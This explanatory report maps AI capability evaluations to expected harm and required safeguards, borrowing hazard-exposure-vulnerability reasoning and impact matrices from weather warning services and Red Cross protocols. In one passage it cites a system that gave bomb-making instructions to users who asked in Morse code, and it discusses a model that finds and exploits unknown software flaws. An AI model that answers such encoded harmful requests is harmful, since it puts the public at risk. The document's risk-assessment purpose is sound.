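# Mapping AI capability levels to expected harms and required responses

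## Background: capability, harm and response

AI developers test what a model can do before they release it, such as whether it can write software or plan a laboratory procedure. Developers and the governments that oversee them then have to use the results to decide how much harm to expect and what precautions to demand. To do this, they need to link a measured capability, an expected harm and a required response.

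Laws and public commitments already assume a link between AI capabilities and harm. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, concerns risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act asks developers for "state of the art" risk modeling but doesn't define the phrase. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what the state of the art is. Part of the difficulty is that California's law defines harm in deaths and dollars, and no capability test gives results in those units.

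The response is usually a safeguard, meaning any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm. A developer can limit who uses a model, monitor what they do with it, or guard the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with the hardware can use to run a copy). The developer can also delay a release or pause development.

### What a capability evaluation measures

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can and cannot do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks such a test into its parts. The evaluator picks a task and specifies the system under test, including the tools it may use and its budget of queries or tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). The evaluator then decides what counts as a good answer and chooses a metric that turns the answers into a number. The result depends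 on these choices. For example, a model that solved 60 of 100 tasks with a code interpreter and a given budget might solve 80 with a better tool or ten times the budget.

Carro and colleagues exclude "impact evaluations" from their definition of capability evaluation. Impact evaluations measure a system's effects after deployment, typically with human subjects, and treat the system's help as an intervention. Capability evaluations by this definition do not measure harm to the world, so a developer who wants to know about it needs further evidence.

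Some evidence about harm concerns the model, and some concerns the person using it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes a system's capabilities from its propensities, meaning its tendency to use them, and treats both as necessary for judging how likely harm is. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues for measuring uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with a model than with the tools they already had. A model adds little by reciting a dangerous procedure that is already in a library textbook. But even a model that cannot finish a task alone may help a partly skilled person past the one step where they would have given up.

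A test score can overstate or understate an AI system's ability. Benchmarks (standardized sets of test tasks) often overestimate how useful a system is in practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which cites an AI agent whose code worked but needed substantial human repair before it could be used in a real project. Results also depend on how the tester phrases the request, so a failed attempt does not prove that the system lacks the ability. The Singapore document describes a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release.

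Most current assessments still examine a model in isolation. More realistic tests would help, but they are slow and costly, and they can create new risks in areas that touch national security, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out. Jackson and colleagues conclude that capability tests establish that an ability exists, but not how likely or severe any resulting harm would be.

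### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers have long dealt with a similar gap between the strength of a storm and the damage it does. They divide the problem into three factors. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a storm. Exposure is the people, systems or assets that the hazard can reach. Vulnerability is how badly the hazard would harm them. A house on a floodplain is exposed to floods, but it may not be very vulnerable to them if the owner has raised it on stilts.

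The Climate Centre's *The Future of Forecasts*, a guide that the Red Cross Red Crescent produced with the UK Met Office, takes its definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and notes that people have at times used "hazard" to mean risk itself. The guide writes risk as a product:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Risk is zero if any of its factors is zero. *Exposure*, from the United Nations disaster information service PreventionWeb, compares two Category 5 typhoons from 2013 that come close to showing this. Lekima, with winds of about 240 kilometres per hour, had no impact on people or assets. Haiyan followed within weeks, with winds of 315 kilometres per hour, and affected 11 million people and caused more than 6,000 casualties. Although Haiyan was stronger, PreventionWeb attributes the difference in impact to what lay in each storm's path.

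Suppose a storm brings 75 mph gusts to two towns, and each lost roof costs £20,000. The larger town has 10,000 houses, many of them old, and 5% lose their roofs, for a loss of £10 million. The smaller town has 1,000 houses, which local builders designed for wind, and 0.5% lose their roofs, for a loss of £100,000. The hazard is the same in both towns, but the larger town loses 100 times as much because it has ten times as many houses (exposure) and each is ten times as likely to lose its roof (vulnerability).

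The towns are invented, but UK forecasters make the same kind of distinction. In the Met Office's winter guidelines, a gust of 70 to 80 mph indicates a medium impact in the south of the country and a low one in the far north-west, which has very few trees, no railways and no significant bridges. A given gust can also do more harm in summer, when trees are in full leaf and easier for the wind to damage, and more people are outdoors.

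Hurricane Melissa, in October 2025, is a larger and less clear-cut case. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, a US National Hurricane Center briefing, gives preliminary counts of 45 deaths in Jamaica, 43 in Haiti, four in the Dominican Republic and one in Cuba. The storm struck Jamaica at Category 5 and Cuba at Category 3, so part of the difference between their death tolls comes from the hazard. The hazard cannot explain all the variation between countries, since 43 people died in Haiti, which is not on the center's list of hurricane landfalls.

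Preparation probably accounts for some of the rest. Evacuation reduces people's exposure to a storm, though it doesn't weaken the wind. Gustav Cederlöf and Sophie Blackburn, writing on the University of Reading's research blog, report that Cuba's president announced the evacuation of 735,000 people before the storm arrived. WMO's *Brief Preliminary Report on Hurricane Melissa's passage through Eastern Cuba* puts the figure at nearly 700,000. Jamaica's government also ordered evacuations, but many households stayed put, and the shelters held about 25,000 people at their peak.

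Researchers have begun to apply these terms to AI. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and adds response as a fourth determinant of risk. When a model is misused, the hazard is something the model can do, such as attack software. Exposure is the set of systems that someone with the model can reach, and vulnerability is how badly those systems and the people who rely on them would suffer. Jackson and colleagues likewise call capabilities sources of risk and reserve "harm" for damage that has occurred.

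The analogy with storms is imperfect because attackers seek out weak systems, while wind hits strong and weak roofs alike. Averaging over all exposed systems can therefore understate the loss, since the worst-defended systems attract a disproportionate share of attacks. Unlike storms, attackers also adapt when defenders do.

### Expected harm

To compare a likely small loss with an unlikely large one, an analyst needs a common scale. Safety engineers generally treat risk as a combination of probability and severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites an international standard to that effect, along with an older formulation by Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 described risk through a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Expected harm compresses all the scenarios into one number. It is the sum, over possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability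 times its loss:

expected harm = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Here p is the probability of an outcome over some fixed period and L is the loss if it happens. Take a model in its first year of release, with invented figures and two harmful outcomes that cannot both occur:

| Outcome | Probability in the year | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained incident | 10% | $10 million | $1 million |
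| Catastrophe | 0.1% | $10 billion | $10 million |
| Expected harm | | | $11 million |

A contained incident occurs in 10% of cases, a catastrophe occurs in 0.1%, and nothing happens in the remaining 89.9%. Although the catastrophe is a hundred times less likely than the contained incident, it accounts for $10 million of the $11 million in expected harm.

The possible catastrophe also accounts for most of the uncertainty in expected harm. If the analyst has underestimated the chance of a contained incident by a factor of three, expected harm rises from $11 million to $13 million. If the analyst has instead put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% when it is really 0.3%, expected harm rises to $31 million. Analysts would be very slow to discover this second mistake from experience, because the probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% if the yearly chance is 0.1% and 97%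 if it is 0.3%. Ten such years would provide little evidence about which figure is right, even if the model and its surroundings stayed the same, and AI will change too much in that time for them to do so.

A single expected value also doesn't show whether losses are steady or come from rare catastrophes. A loss of $11 million every year has the same expected value as the table above, but a company could budget for the steady loss and might not survive the catastrophe. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* distinguishes extensive risk, which comes from frequent, minor events, from intensive risk, which comes from rarer, severe ones. Regulators in other industries seem to share this concern. Koessler and colleagues observe that when these regulators limit the risk of deaths, they more commonly set several pairs of likelihood and severity than a single expected value.

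### A model that can find and exploit software flaws

The example used throughout is a hypothetical model that can find a flaw in widely used software that the software's developers don't know about, then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to attack the system. An evaluation has confirmed that the model can do both without human help.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had identified nearly all of them on its own. This is the developer's account of its own model. Estimating how much harm to expect from the model requires knowing at least three more things.

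Expected harm also depends on who has access to a model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reports that Anthropic offered the model only to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers. These users largely look for flaws in order to repair them. If criminals obtained the same model, through an open release or by stealing the weights, the expected harm would rise even though its score on every test would stay the same. Koessler and colleagues list the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors among the factors that matter besides capability.

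A patch is a software update that closes a flaw, and it protects only those who install it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Organizations patched only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to SecurityWeek's report on a 2026 study of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon. The harm also depends on what the unpatched machines do, because a flaw in a hospital's network can be as easy to exploit as one in a photo-sharing app and do more damage.

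In the same study, the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. The delay is even longer for a flaw that only an attacker's model has found, because defenders must first discover it and write a patch.

These conditions can worsen without any change in AI. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploited flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way into a network for the first time in the study's 19 years. The study covers incidents up to October 2025, months before Anthropic's announcement. Verizon's researchers attribute the change more to slow patching than to AI assistance, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, though the magazine adds that new models will probably make matters worse.

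The response also changes the expected harm. If the developer gives software makers access to the model a few months before anyone else, they can fix many of the flaws an attacker would have used, and earlier harm estimates no longer apply. Anyone who gives a figure for expected harm therefore has to state which safeguards they assume are in place.

### Three views

There are three main approaches to deciding which safeguards a capability test result calls for. The first sets capability thresholds in advance, levels of measured ability at which a developer must add safeguards, as several companies do in their published frameworks. The second starts with a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood of harm of a given severity, and works back to the capability that would breach it. The third grades warnings by expected impact, as weather services do. Advocates of these approaches disagree on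 whether anyone can build usable loss data for AI (records of past events, their causes and their costs), whether measured capability predicts harm, and whether a threshold should bind the developer whose model crosses it.

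## Warning of impacts: how weather services use an impact matrix

For most of their history, weather services warned only of the weather itself, issuing a warning when a forecast wind speed or rainfall total passed a fixed threshold. Many now warn of the damage they expect the weather to cause, an approach called impact-based forecasting. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, recommends this approach to its members. *WMO Guidelines on Multi-hazard Impact-based Forecast and Warning Services* (Fleming, Rogers and colleagues, 2015), written for the agency, describes the change as a move from what the weather "will be" to what it "will do".

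### Good forecasts that didn't prevent harm

Tropical Cyclone Fitow brought Shanghai 156 mm of rain in 18 hours in October 2013, the most since 1961. The city's forecasters followed their procedures, raised the warning level as the rain grew heavier, and alerted over 18 million people. But they issued the orange alert at 5:36 a.m. and the red alert at 7:38 a.m., on the first working day after a national holiday. Many commuters had already left home, 97 roads flooded, and people asked why the warnings had come so late. The forecasters had waited for the rain to pass the threshold for a red alert. Fleming and colleagues point out that forecasters working to such thresholds don't usually consider who will be exposed to the weather, in this case rush-hour commuters.

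Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines a month later. The national weather agency gave accurate and timely warnings of wind and heavy rain, but many of the victims died in the storm surge, the seawater that the wind drove ashore. Fleming and colleagues think that better knowledge of the surge risk would probably have led to earlier and larger evacuations.

Similarly, in July 2021 forecasters predicted extreme rain in western Germany days ahead, yet the floods killed more than 180 people. Most of them died in the valley of the Ahr, a small river that many residents did not expect to rise so high. WMO (2021) added a second part to its guidelines, on hazards that set off further hazards, as when a cyclone causes a flood that then cuts off power and hospitals. At its launch, Cyrille Honoré, a WMO director, said that better warnings had reduced deaths from weather, but that the number was still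 needlessly high because people did not understand the potential impacts (Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre).

A weather service can move in stages from warning of weather to warning of its impacts. Fleming and colleagues illustrate the stages with a day of heavy rain, and the table gives shortened versions of their examples.

| Kind of warning | Example | What the forecaster considers |
|---|---|---|
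| Fixed threshold | 30 to 40 mm of rain between 2 p.m. and midnight | Hazard |
| Threshold that varies by place or time | 15 to 20 mm of rain, which merits a warning because it will fall during rush hour | Hazard, vulnerability |
| Impact-based warning | 20 to 30 mm of rain, which may flood and close roads in the south-east | Hazard, vulnerability |
| Impact warning | Journeys on a named road likely to take an hour longer | Hazard, vulnerability, exposure |

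Heat warning thresholds can differ considerably even within a small country. In Croatia, a moderate heatwave hazard starts at a maximum temperature of 32.1°C in the town of Gospić but 35.5°C in Knin. Only the last kind of warning in the table requires the forecaster to know exactly who or what is exposed to the hazard, and in many countries a civil protection agency has to supply that information. The Climate Centre calls both of the last two kinds "impact-based".

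### How a service produces a warning

The Climate Centre advises a weather service to begin with one hazard and one group of users, such as floods and the agency that repairs roads. The service should weigh how much harm the hazard does, how well forecasters can predict it, and whether they can do so early enough for anyone to act. A service may have to leave out a very damaging hazard that it cannot yet forecast well.

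The next task is to find out what impacts the hazard has had before. In the Teso region of Uganda, the Red Cross wanted to forecast river floods, but the only local river gauge had observations from just 2009 to 2013. The team searched old newspapers and disaster records for past floods and worked out how high the river had been each time. In the Philippines, a model trained on 27 past typhoons predicts what percentage of houses in each municipality a new one will destroy. Both samples are small, but the Climate Centre holds that sparse records make a forecast less certain without ruling it out, provided that the forecaster includes the extra uncertainty in the stated likelihood.

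The service then adds data on exposure and vulnerability, such as where people live and what their roofs are made of. These data go out of date, because many governments hold a census only every five or ten years and a storm can change a town's vulnerability overnight. Official statistics may also omit informal settlements, whose residents are often among the most vulnerable.

According to Fleming and colleagues, forecasters can estimate the level of impact in three ways. They can use a model that includes exposure and vulnerability, ask experts who know the area, or infer the impact from the strength of the hazard alone. The last option is the easiest, but it has the same weakness as the old thresholds. The UK's Vehicle OverTurning model is an example of the first, and combines forecasts of wind speed and direction with data on the road network to estimate where vehicles will blow over.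 For a storm on 28 October 2013, the model placed the greatest risk away from the strongest winds.

Weather services rarely know enough to set impact levels alone. Argentina's service developed its heat thresholds with the health ministry, and the Met Office belongs to the Natural Hazards Partnership, a group of 19 British public bodies that began work in 2011. The other members know things that meteorologists don't, such as which hospitals a flood would cut off.

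The forecaster must also judge how likely the impact is. Services run a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions and count how many runs produce the hazard. If 10 runs out of 50 bring gusts above 80 mph, the chance of such gusts is roughly 20%. The chance of serious damage may be lower, because nobody knows exactly how many trees or roofs would fail at that speed. The Climate Centre therefore asks forecasters to account for uncertainty about exposure and vulnerability as well as the weather.

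The last steps are to combine impact and likelihood into a warning level, issue the warning, and check afterwards whether it was right.

### The Met Office matrix

The Met Office set up the UK's National Severe Weather Warning Service in 1988, after the Great Storm of 1987, according to *UK weather warnings*. More than a decade ago it began to use an impact matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity of impact whose cells give the warning level. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, credit the Met Office with pioneering the method for weather warnings. Services in Indonesia, South Africa and Barbados also use it.

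The matrix has four columns for impact, rising from very low on the left to high on the right, and four rows for likelihood, rising from very low at the bottom to high at the top. The forecaster ticks one cell, and its color is the color of the warning.

The four cells in the left-hand column are green, meaning no warning, because an event with very little impact does not merit one however likely it is. Along the top row, where the impact is very likely, the color changes from green to yellow, then amber, then red as the impact becomes more severe. The top right cell is the only red one, so the Met Office issues a red warning only when it is confident of a severe impact. Down the right-hand column, where the impact is severe, the color changes from red through amber to yellow as the impact becomes very unlikely. Most of the remaining cells are yellow or amber.

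The Met Office's *When and why do we issue weather warnings* gives general advice for each warning color: to check the forecast and take precautions for yellow, to change plans and protect property for amber, and to act immediately to stay safe for red.

Suppose that on a Monday in January forecasters spot a storm that could reach southern England on Friday. It misses the country in 47 of 50 model runs, but in the other three it brings gusts above 80 mph, which the Met Office's winter guidelines treat as a high impact in the south. The chance is about 6%, so the forecaster ticks the bottom right cell and issues a yellow warning. By Wednesday 25 runs show the storm hitting the south, so the likelihood is medium and the warning turns amber. By Thursday evening 45 runs show it, and the forecaster ticks the top right cell and issues a red warning. The warning level rose only because the storm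 became more likely, as the expected impact was high all week.

In the far north-west of the country, gusts of 85 mph count as a medium impact, so the warning would stay amber even at 90% likelihood.

On the Monday, the forecaster could have described the most likely outcome, which was that nothing would happen. The Climate Centre discusses a similar case, in which most forecasts show a cyclone moving away from a coastal city and one shows it passing straight through the center. The Centre suggests that a weather service would typically warn of the unlikely disaster, because people need time to prepare.

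The drawback is that yellow can mean two very different things. Assurity Consulting's *What is The National Severe Weather Warning Service (NSWWS)?* explains that a yellow warning may concern disruption in a few places, or much more severe impacts that are much less certain. Suppose the severe storm has a 6% chance of occurring and would cost £500 million, while a milder one has a 90% chance and would cost £5 million. Both warnings are yellow, but the expected loss is £30 million for the severe storm and £4.5 million for the milder one. The Met Office's *Weather warnings guide* therefore tells people to read each warning to find out which impacts it concerns and how likely they are.

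### What is wrong with the matrix

Taggart and Wilke, of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, find three faults in the structure of the Met Office matrix. The first is that the bottom row, which covers the lowest likelihood, includes yellow. An earlier description of the matrix defined that likelihood as anything under 20%, with no lower limit. There is always some chance of a severe storm, even if it is one in a million, so a forecaster who followed the matrix literally would keep the whole country under a permanent yellow warning.

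The second fault can make a more dangerous forecast produce a lower warning. It arises when the columns are separate categories, so that a forecaster gives separate probabilities for moderate, severe and extreme events. Suppose a service warns only when one of these probabilities reaches 10%. Forecast A gives each category a 9% chance, while forecast B gives a moderate event 11% and the others zero. Forecast B gets a yellow warning and forecast A gets none, although the chance of at least a moderate event is 27% under forecast A.

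The third fault is that each warning gets only one tick on the matrix. A storm that will probably do moderate damage may also have a small chance of doing extreme damage, and one tick cannot show both.

Another problem is that services often describe impact levels in words, such as "some disruption", so two forecasters who agree on every probability may place the same event in different columns.

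Taggart and Wilke concede that the Met Office's practice is better than its matrix. Its forecasters need some real likelihood of harm before they warn, and the software that suggests warnings also has a minimum probability. The matrix's faults matter more to someone who copies it without the forecasters' unwritten habits.

In their repaired matrix, each column covers events of at least a given severity, so "moderate or worse" includes severe and extreme events. The forecaster chooses a likelihood for every column instead of placing one tick, and the highest resulting color becomes the warning. The bottom row and the left-hand column never produce a warning, and the color can never fall as likelihood or severity rises. The table shows their example matrix, for 24-hour rainfall in Sydney, without its left-hand column.

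| Probability | Over 100 mm | Over 150 mm | Over 200 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | Orange | Red | Red |
| 40% to under 70% | Yellow | Orange | Red |
| 10% to under 40% | Yellow | Yellow | Orange |
| Under 10% | None | None | None |

In the worked example, a forecaster estimates a 66% chance of more than 100 mm, which gives yellow. The forecaster puts the chances of exceeding 150 mm and 200 mm at between 10% and 40% each, which gives yellow and orange respectively. The warning is therefore orange. A forecaster who could make only one tick on the matrix might have placed it on the most likely outcome and issued a yellow warning.

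With these columns, forecasts A and B would both produce a yellow warning. The repair stops the more dangerous forecast from ranking below the other, but doesn't make it rank above.

The fix also leaves some unlikely but severe events without a warning. In the Sydney matrix, a 9% chance of more than 200 mm of rain gets no warning, whereas the Met Office would issue a yellow one for a severe event that unlikely. A service concerned about rare disasters can set the lowest threshold at 1% instead of 10%, since the framework works with any number. But whatever threshold it chooses, it will issue no warning for events less likely than that.

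Taggart and Wilke also allow a service to use different matrices as an event approaches. In their example, the highest warning two days ahead is yellow, and forecasters can issue orange and red warnings only later. This prevents early red warnings that forecasters then have to withdraw, but the public may not learn how serious a threat is until the event is closer.

### Checking whether a warning was right

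The Met Office has assessed its amber and red warnings with a scoring form, which the Climate Centre reproduces as it stood in March 2015. Assessors gave up to three points each for the level of impact, the area and the timing. A total of eight or nine was "excellent guidance", six or seven was "good", three to five was "poor", and anything lower was "very poor".

The form was lenient. A warning of medium impacts when actual impacts were very low would still earn one point for impact. If the area and timing were right, it would score seven out of nine and count as good guidance. The form also recorded the forecast likelihood but gave no points for it. Assessors could hardly have judged likelihood from a single storm, because an event forecast with a 20% chance should not happen four times out of five. They would need to compare many forecasts with what happened.

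Taggart and Wilke propose a score that does this. They illustrate it with an imaginary river town where a flood above six meters would cut off a third of the residents. The residents consider a missed flood four times as bad as a false alarm. Under a version of the cost-loss rule, which compares the cost of acting with the loss that acting avoids, the town should therefore warn when the chance of such a flood is at least 20%. The forecaster gets 0.2 penalty points for a false alarm, 0.8 for a miss and none for a correct forecast, so a lower average score is better.

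These penalties give the forecaster no reason to exaggerate or play down the risk. If the true chance of a flood is p, a forecaster who warns expects to lose 0.2 × (1 − p), and one who doesn't warn expects to lose 0.8 × p. The two are equal when p is 20%, so a forecaster expects to lose less by warning only when p is above 20%.

The score also multiplies each penalty by the importance of the decision. In the example, the residents rate the decision between orange and red ten times as important as the decision between no warning and yellow, because a mistake about a red warning can lead to a needless evacuation or leave families stranded. The penalty is therefore 8 points for a missed red warning and 0.5 for a missed yellow one, which has a threshold of 50%.

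Taggart and Wilke tested the score on a million simulated days of temperature forecasts by six invented forecasters. Three had the best information. The one who followed the rules averaged 0.066, while the one who warned too readily and the one who warned too reluctantly both averaged 0.069. A forecaster who knew only the season's conditions scored 0.188, and one who never warned scored 0.418. The score ranked them correctly, but its designers built the simulation and knew the true probabilities. The results suggest that better information matters much more than following the thresholds exactly, at least when the deviations are as small as these.

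Taggart and Wilke then applied the framework to rain from Tropical Cyclone Jasper, which hit Queensland in December 2023. On the morning of 17 December, a European forecasting system that runs its model 51 times gave Cairns a 15% chance of more than 415 mm, the local threshold for extreme rain. This produced an orange warning. Cairns received 370 mm, which was severe but not extreme. A single high-resolution run from the same forecasting center had predicted 57 mm. Across 177 rain gauges, the 51-run system scored best on each of the three days when forecasts were issued. But every system mostly missed the heavy rain on one stretch of coast, and the ranking sometimes changed when they changed the weights. Taggart and Wilke say that one cyclone cannot establish which system is better.

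Taggart and Wilke tested their method on rainfall, which a gauge can measure. A service that warns of impacts needs records of how many roads closed or houses flooded, which are harder to obtain. Taggart and Wilke say their method works for impacts that a service defines precisely and can observe, but acknowledge that suitable observations remain a challenge. An earlier attempt to verify the Met Office's warnings more objectively also ran into difficulties.

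A good warning makes people move their cars and leave their houses, so the damage is smaller than forecast. Even with perfect damage records, an assessor who doesn't know about the evacuation may conclude that the forecaster exaggerated. The Climate Centre therefore tells services to record how people responded to a warning as well as the harm that occurred.

### Does impact wording change what people do?

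Met Office research found that members of the public did not understand the matrix, and neither did a significant proportion of people working in civil protection and disaster response. The Met Office made a video and a training course for these professionals, who use the matrix to decide what to do. For the public, it tried to replace the matrix with words.

A survey using three word-sorting exercises produced a usable set of words for probability. Finding words for impact was harder, because "medium" confused people and they disagreed about what some alternatives, such as "significant" and "severe", meant. The Met Office stopped using one-word impact levels in its public warnings and now lists the specific impacts it expects. It also dropped the slogans "be aware", "be prepared" and "take action", which it had attached to the warning levels. It had reserved "take action" for high impacts,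 although people also need to act to avoid low and medium ones.

The Climate Centre cites a 2018 study by Potter and colleagues, working in New Zealand, which found that the public understands warnings and perceives risk better when the warnings describe the expected impact. It also presents results from an experiment, which it credits to Golding and colleagues (2019), comparing standard and impact-based warnings, each with and without advice on what to do. Participants rated the warnings on a five-point scale for five aspects of how they perceived the information. The Climate Centre concludes that adding advice makes impact-based warnings even more effective.

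Neither result shows that people act differently in a real storm. People can understand a warning and still stay at home, as many Jamaican households did before Hurricane Melissa. Philippe Weyrich of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich makes a stronger claim, that impact-based warnings "increased the likelihood that people would take protective action" (quoted by the Climate Centre from *The Washington Post*). There is therefore better evidence that impact wording improves understanding than that it changes behavior, and the advice given with a warning may matter as much as the description of the damage.

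Different wording from different sources can also undo the benefit. In November 2017, four Swiss weather providers issued warnings for the same rainy day near Lake Lugano. Two were yellow, one was orange and one was purple, and they covered different periods and amounts of rain. All four forecasts could be verified as accurate, but a resident who saw more than one would have had trouble deciding what to do. Emergency agencies can avoid this confusion by agreeing months or years in advance what each will do at each warning level.

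## Tying warnings to actions: triggers, costs and false alarms

A warning reduces harm only if someone acts on it. Agencies therefore agree on a trigger, a measurable condition such as a forecast river level, and on the action to take when the forecast reaches it. Some agreements leave little discretion, such as the Red Cross's, which releases money when a forecast passes a set threshold. England's heat-health alerts leave more, because they suggest actions and let local bodies decide which to take.

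### Red Cross early action protocols

In 2018 the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) began using its Disaster Response Emergency Fund to pay for action before disasters as well as after them. To draw on this money, a national society needs an approved early action protocol. PreventionWeb's *Financing the forecast-based early action protocols* explains that each protocol states when to act, what to do and how much money is available. The protocols cover extreme events that occur about once every five years.

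A trigger can combine a hazard with its expected impact. The Climate Centre gives an invented example of a flood forecast for professional users. In it, a river will pass its alert level in five days and stay above it for three more, and the flood is likely to destroy over 25% of household assets and affect over 40% of the population. A protocol could use any of these numbers as its trigger.

The budget covers three costs. A society receives money every year to stay ready and a one-time payment to store supplies where people will need them. It receives money for the early actions only when the forecast meets the trigger. The society and the fund agree in advance on how much to spend and on what, so they don't have to negotiate while a storm approaches.

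Reaching that agreement is slow. Devex's *Could we deliver aid before a disaster strikes* reported that a society might need two years to write a protocol. In 2022 IFRC introduced a simplified version, with less demanding trigger rules and a budget of up to 220,000 Swiss francs. IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025), which drew on 36 interviews, found that most simplified protocols still took six to 12 months to develop. Approval then took an average of 205 days, compared with 191 for a full protocol. Societies struggled most with working out the impacts of past events and choosing a threshold.

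Five simplified protocols had been activated by June 2025. In Greece, the Red Cross activated its heatwave protocol on 8 June 2024, and IFRC approved the request the same day. Staff prepared on 9 June and began work on 10 June. The heatwave lasted about ten days, so the Red Cross worked beyond the planned five days.

Djibouti's flood forecast met the trigger for early action on 14 November 2023, and the country's Red Crescent society notified IFRC the next day. The money arrived seven days later, when the early actions were almost over. The society could start on time only because it had its own money. The forecast flood peak did not occur.

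A trigger can also miss a disaster. When severe floods hit Pakistan in September 2025, the country's simplified protocol did not activate, partly because cloudbursts and flash floods struck places outside the area it covered. On 29 and 31 August, river forecasts had met two triggers in a new, full protocol, but IFRC had not yet given that protocol final approval, so the fund could not pay. German donors covered the cost.

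Some triggers depend on information that other people control. Colombia's protocol for people fleeing armed conflict relies partly on official documents, such as the minutes of a government committee. IFRC found that armed groups sometimes cause officials to delay or suppress these documents. The protocol aims to start work within 72 hours, but it may fail to activate where armed groups are strongest.

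More protocols have not yet led to more activations. IFRC (2026) reports that the fund allocated 12.7 million francs to action ahead of disasters in 2025, up from 9.4 million in 2024, and that 17 more national societies had protocols approved. But there were eight activations, the same as in each of the previous three years. IFRC expected an increase and is studying why there wasn't one. Thresholds based on old records might be one reason, although they could as easily cause too many activations as too few. The Climate Centre's *Future fit anticipatory action* recommends triggers that change as risks change, actions that match the severity of the event, and regular exercises to test the plans.

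### Heat-health alerts in England

The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) warns health and care services in England about hot weather. It and the Met Office choose a yellow, amber or red alert using a matrix of impact and likelihood. Different bodies have different "action cards", which list suggested actions for each color.

The *Heat-Health Alert action card for national government* is for bodies such as NHS England and the Cabinet Office. *Heat-Health Alerting system*, the guidance for health and social care providers, comes with shorter cards for hospitals and home care services. The *Heat-Health Alert action card for commissioners* is for the bodies that plan and pay for local services, and the table summarises its main suggestions.

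| Alert | Expected effect | Suggested actions for commissioners |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Very vulnerable people struggle, or a worse outcome is possible but uncertain | Make sure staff know the hot-weather plan, send advice to vulnerable groups, check that organizers of large events have considered the heat |
| Amber | The whole health service feels the effects | Put the plan into operation, help organizations reduce unnecessary travel, review the safety of public events, mobilize volunteers |
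| Red | Even healthy people are at risk of dying | Follow local emergency plans, join the wider emergency response, continue most of the amber actions |

The lists for amber and red are nearly the same. The main difference is who coordinates the response, since at red the central government will declare an emergency if severe heat affects other sectors and several agencies need to work together.

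Much of the work has to happen before any alert. The card suggests that commissioners consider keeping a register of the most vulnerable people, and that staff know their local plan by 1 June. A local authority that starts compiling its register during a heatwave will probably finish too late.

The alerts of June 2026 show how a service can raise its warning in steps. On 18 June UKHSA put four regions under amber alerts and two under yellow. Two days later it announced that all nine regions would be under an alert from 22 June, six of them amber. On 22 June it issued a red alert for those six, to start at 1 a.m. on 24 June. This was the second red heat-health alert, after one in July 2022. UKHSA lowered the alert to amber on the evening of 26 June.

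Hospitals and councils in the six regions therefore had less than two days' notice of the red alert. Four of the regions had already spent more than five days on amber, when they could carry out their plans, but the East and West Midlands had moved up from yellow less than two days before the red alert began.

Unlike a Red Cross protocol, an action card doesn't release money or oblige anyone to act. Its actions are examples for local organizations to adapt. A town with many elderly residents can do more than the card suggests, but a red alert doesn't guarantee that anyone has taken any particular action.

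### Separating urgency, severity and certainty

A single color combines several pieces of information that people may need individually. The Common Alerting Protocol, a standard digital format for emergency messages, keeps them separate. *Communicating for Life-saving Action* (Christian, Cerrudo and colleagues, 2022) reported that 85% of the world's population lived in countries that used the protocol, though the poorest countries used it least.

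*Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, a technical specification from the standards organization OASIS, requires the sender to choose a code for each of three properties of the event. The table leaves out "unknown", which is an option for all three.

| Property | Codes |
|---|---|
| Urgency: when people should respond | Immediate, expected (within the next hour), future, past |
| Severity: how great the threat is to life or property | Extreme, severe, moderate, minor |
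| Certainty: how likely the event is | Observed, likely (above about 50%), possible (about 50% or less), unlikely (close to 0%) |

For example, a yellow warning from the Met Office can mean a 6% chance of severe damage or a 90% chance of minor disruption. Under the protocol, the first would be rated severe and possible, and the second minor and likely.

Urgency means how soon people must respond, which may be well before the event. If a cyclone is four days away and a hospital needs four days to move its patients, the hospital has to start immediately.

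The certainty codes are too broad for many triggers. "Possible" covers both a 6% chance and a 45% chance, so an agency that wants to act at 20% can't tell from the code whether to do so. The sender can put the exact probability in an extra field, but the standard doesn't require it.

It also doesn't require the sender to recommend an action. The sender can include a code for one, such as evacuating, taking shelter or carrying out an existing plan. Leaving this optional suits weather services, which often have no authority to order an evacuation. Christian and colleagues explain that a scientific agency can describe the hazard and tell people to await instructions, and the civil authority can then send the same description with evacuation routes added.

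### The cost-loss rule

None of these systems sets the probability of disaster at which someone should act. The cost-loss rule gives that probability if the cost of acting and the loss that acting avoids are both known.

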